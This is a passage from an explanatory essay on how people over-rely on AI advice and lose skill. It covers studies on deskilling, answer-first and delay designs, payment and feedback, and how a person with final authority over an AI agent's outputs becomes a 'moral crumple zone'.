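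Even if the AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have been less attentive on days without the AI because they had got used to its help. Attention might return within days, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild, so testing the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help to distinguish the two explanations. A stronger design would introduce the system at different centres in a random order and use the centres still waiting as a comparison.

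The Polish study compares periods before and after AI, so it can't show whether a more capable system would do more damage. Dell'Acqua's experiment did vary the AI's quality, and according to its abstract, recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. But their advantage over recruiters without AI went from 3.3 points in the first half of the main task to 3.1 in the second. An hour's work is also unlikely to show a lasting change in skill.

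In theory, a better AI could still erode skill faster, because it leaves people less to do. For the agent that gets 2% of its notices wrong, checking and missed errors together cost the office $1.60 per notice while the analyst catches 70% of the errors. If she gets out of practice and catches only 40%, the total rises to $2.20. Without checking, errors would cost $2.00 per notice, so the office would do better to stop checking, which would give her even less practice.

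Suppose that writing one notice in 20 by hand, at $6 each, kept her catch rate at 70%. The average cost would be

0.95 × $1.60 + 0.05 × $6 = $1.82,

which is less than either alternative. Airlines do something similar. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, the industry has learned to encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then so that they keep their skills. The right amount of practice depends on how quickly people forget, which an office would have to measure.

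### What the remedies cost

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is the most direct way to keep them thinking. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other designs with 199 people. One of the other designs made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and the other showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

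Answering first also takes time. If the analyst wrote every notice herself before reading the agent's version, each would cost $7 instead of $6, and she wouldn't need the agent. Answering first suits judgements that benefit from a second view, such as what caused the March dip. It can also make people stick to a wrong answer. In the medical trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who answered first were slightly less accurate than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

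A delay helps only if people use the time to think. In Shaw and Nave's second study, which didn't test forced delays, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had unlimited time. When they consulted the chatbot, those with 30 seconds followed 72% of its wrong answers, and those with unlimited time followed 75%. Extra time made people more accurate overall but no better at rejecting bad advice. A forced delay would also slow down every case, including the many in which the AI is right.

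Warnings are easy to give, but people get used to them. Many drivers in the test-track experiments crashed despite instructions and reminders. Collins suggests instead describing a good AI in the more cautious words that Dell'Acqua used for the weaker one. Nobody has shown that this would work, and if it did, people might also reject more of the AI's good advice.

In Shaw and Nave's third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were judging the advice better, not just trusting it less.

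Wrong advice still did a lot of damage.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Payment and feedback helped people resist bad advice but improved their own reasoning even more, so misleading advice from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by a larger amount. The study can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. An office could easily pay for accuracy, but it often can't give feedback because it doesn't know whether an answer is right, as with the cause of the March dip.

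### Judgement and final authority

A person with final authority can overrule the AI at any time, but she may not see a reason to if she is out of practice or feels sure of an answer because the agent gave it fluently. Her approval then adds little protection, although she remains responsible for the result. The Straits Times column cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this position, the "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

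Requiring approval from a more experienced person doesn't solve the problem by itself. The same column reports that Amazon asks senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Experience should help, but a senior engineer with 50 changes to approve has the same reasons as the analyst to check less. The engineer needs time set aside to read the changes and credit for the errors she finds.

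Final authority also includes the right to give no answer. By Thursday the agent will have produced an explanation for the March dip, whether or not the evidence supports one. The experiments on film questions suggest that the analyst will find it harder to write "cause unknown" once she has read it. The office could ask her to record her own explanation and her confidence in it before she reads the agent's, with "unknown" as one of the choices. If she then changes "unknown" to "strike", she should have to name evidence for the change beyond the agent's assertion.
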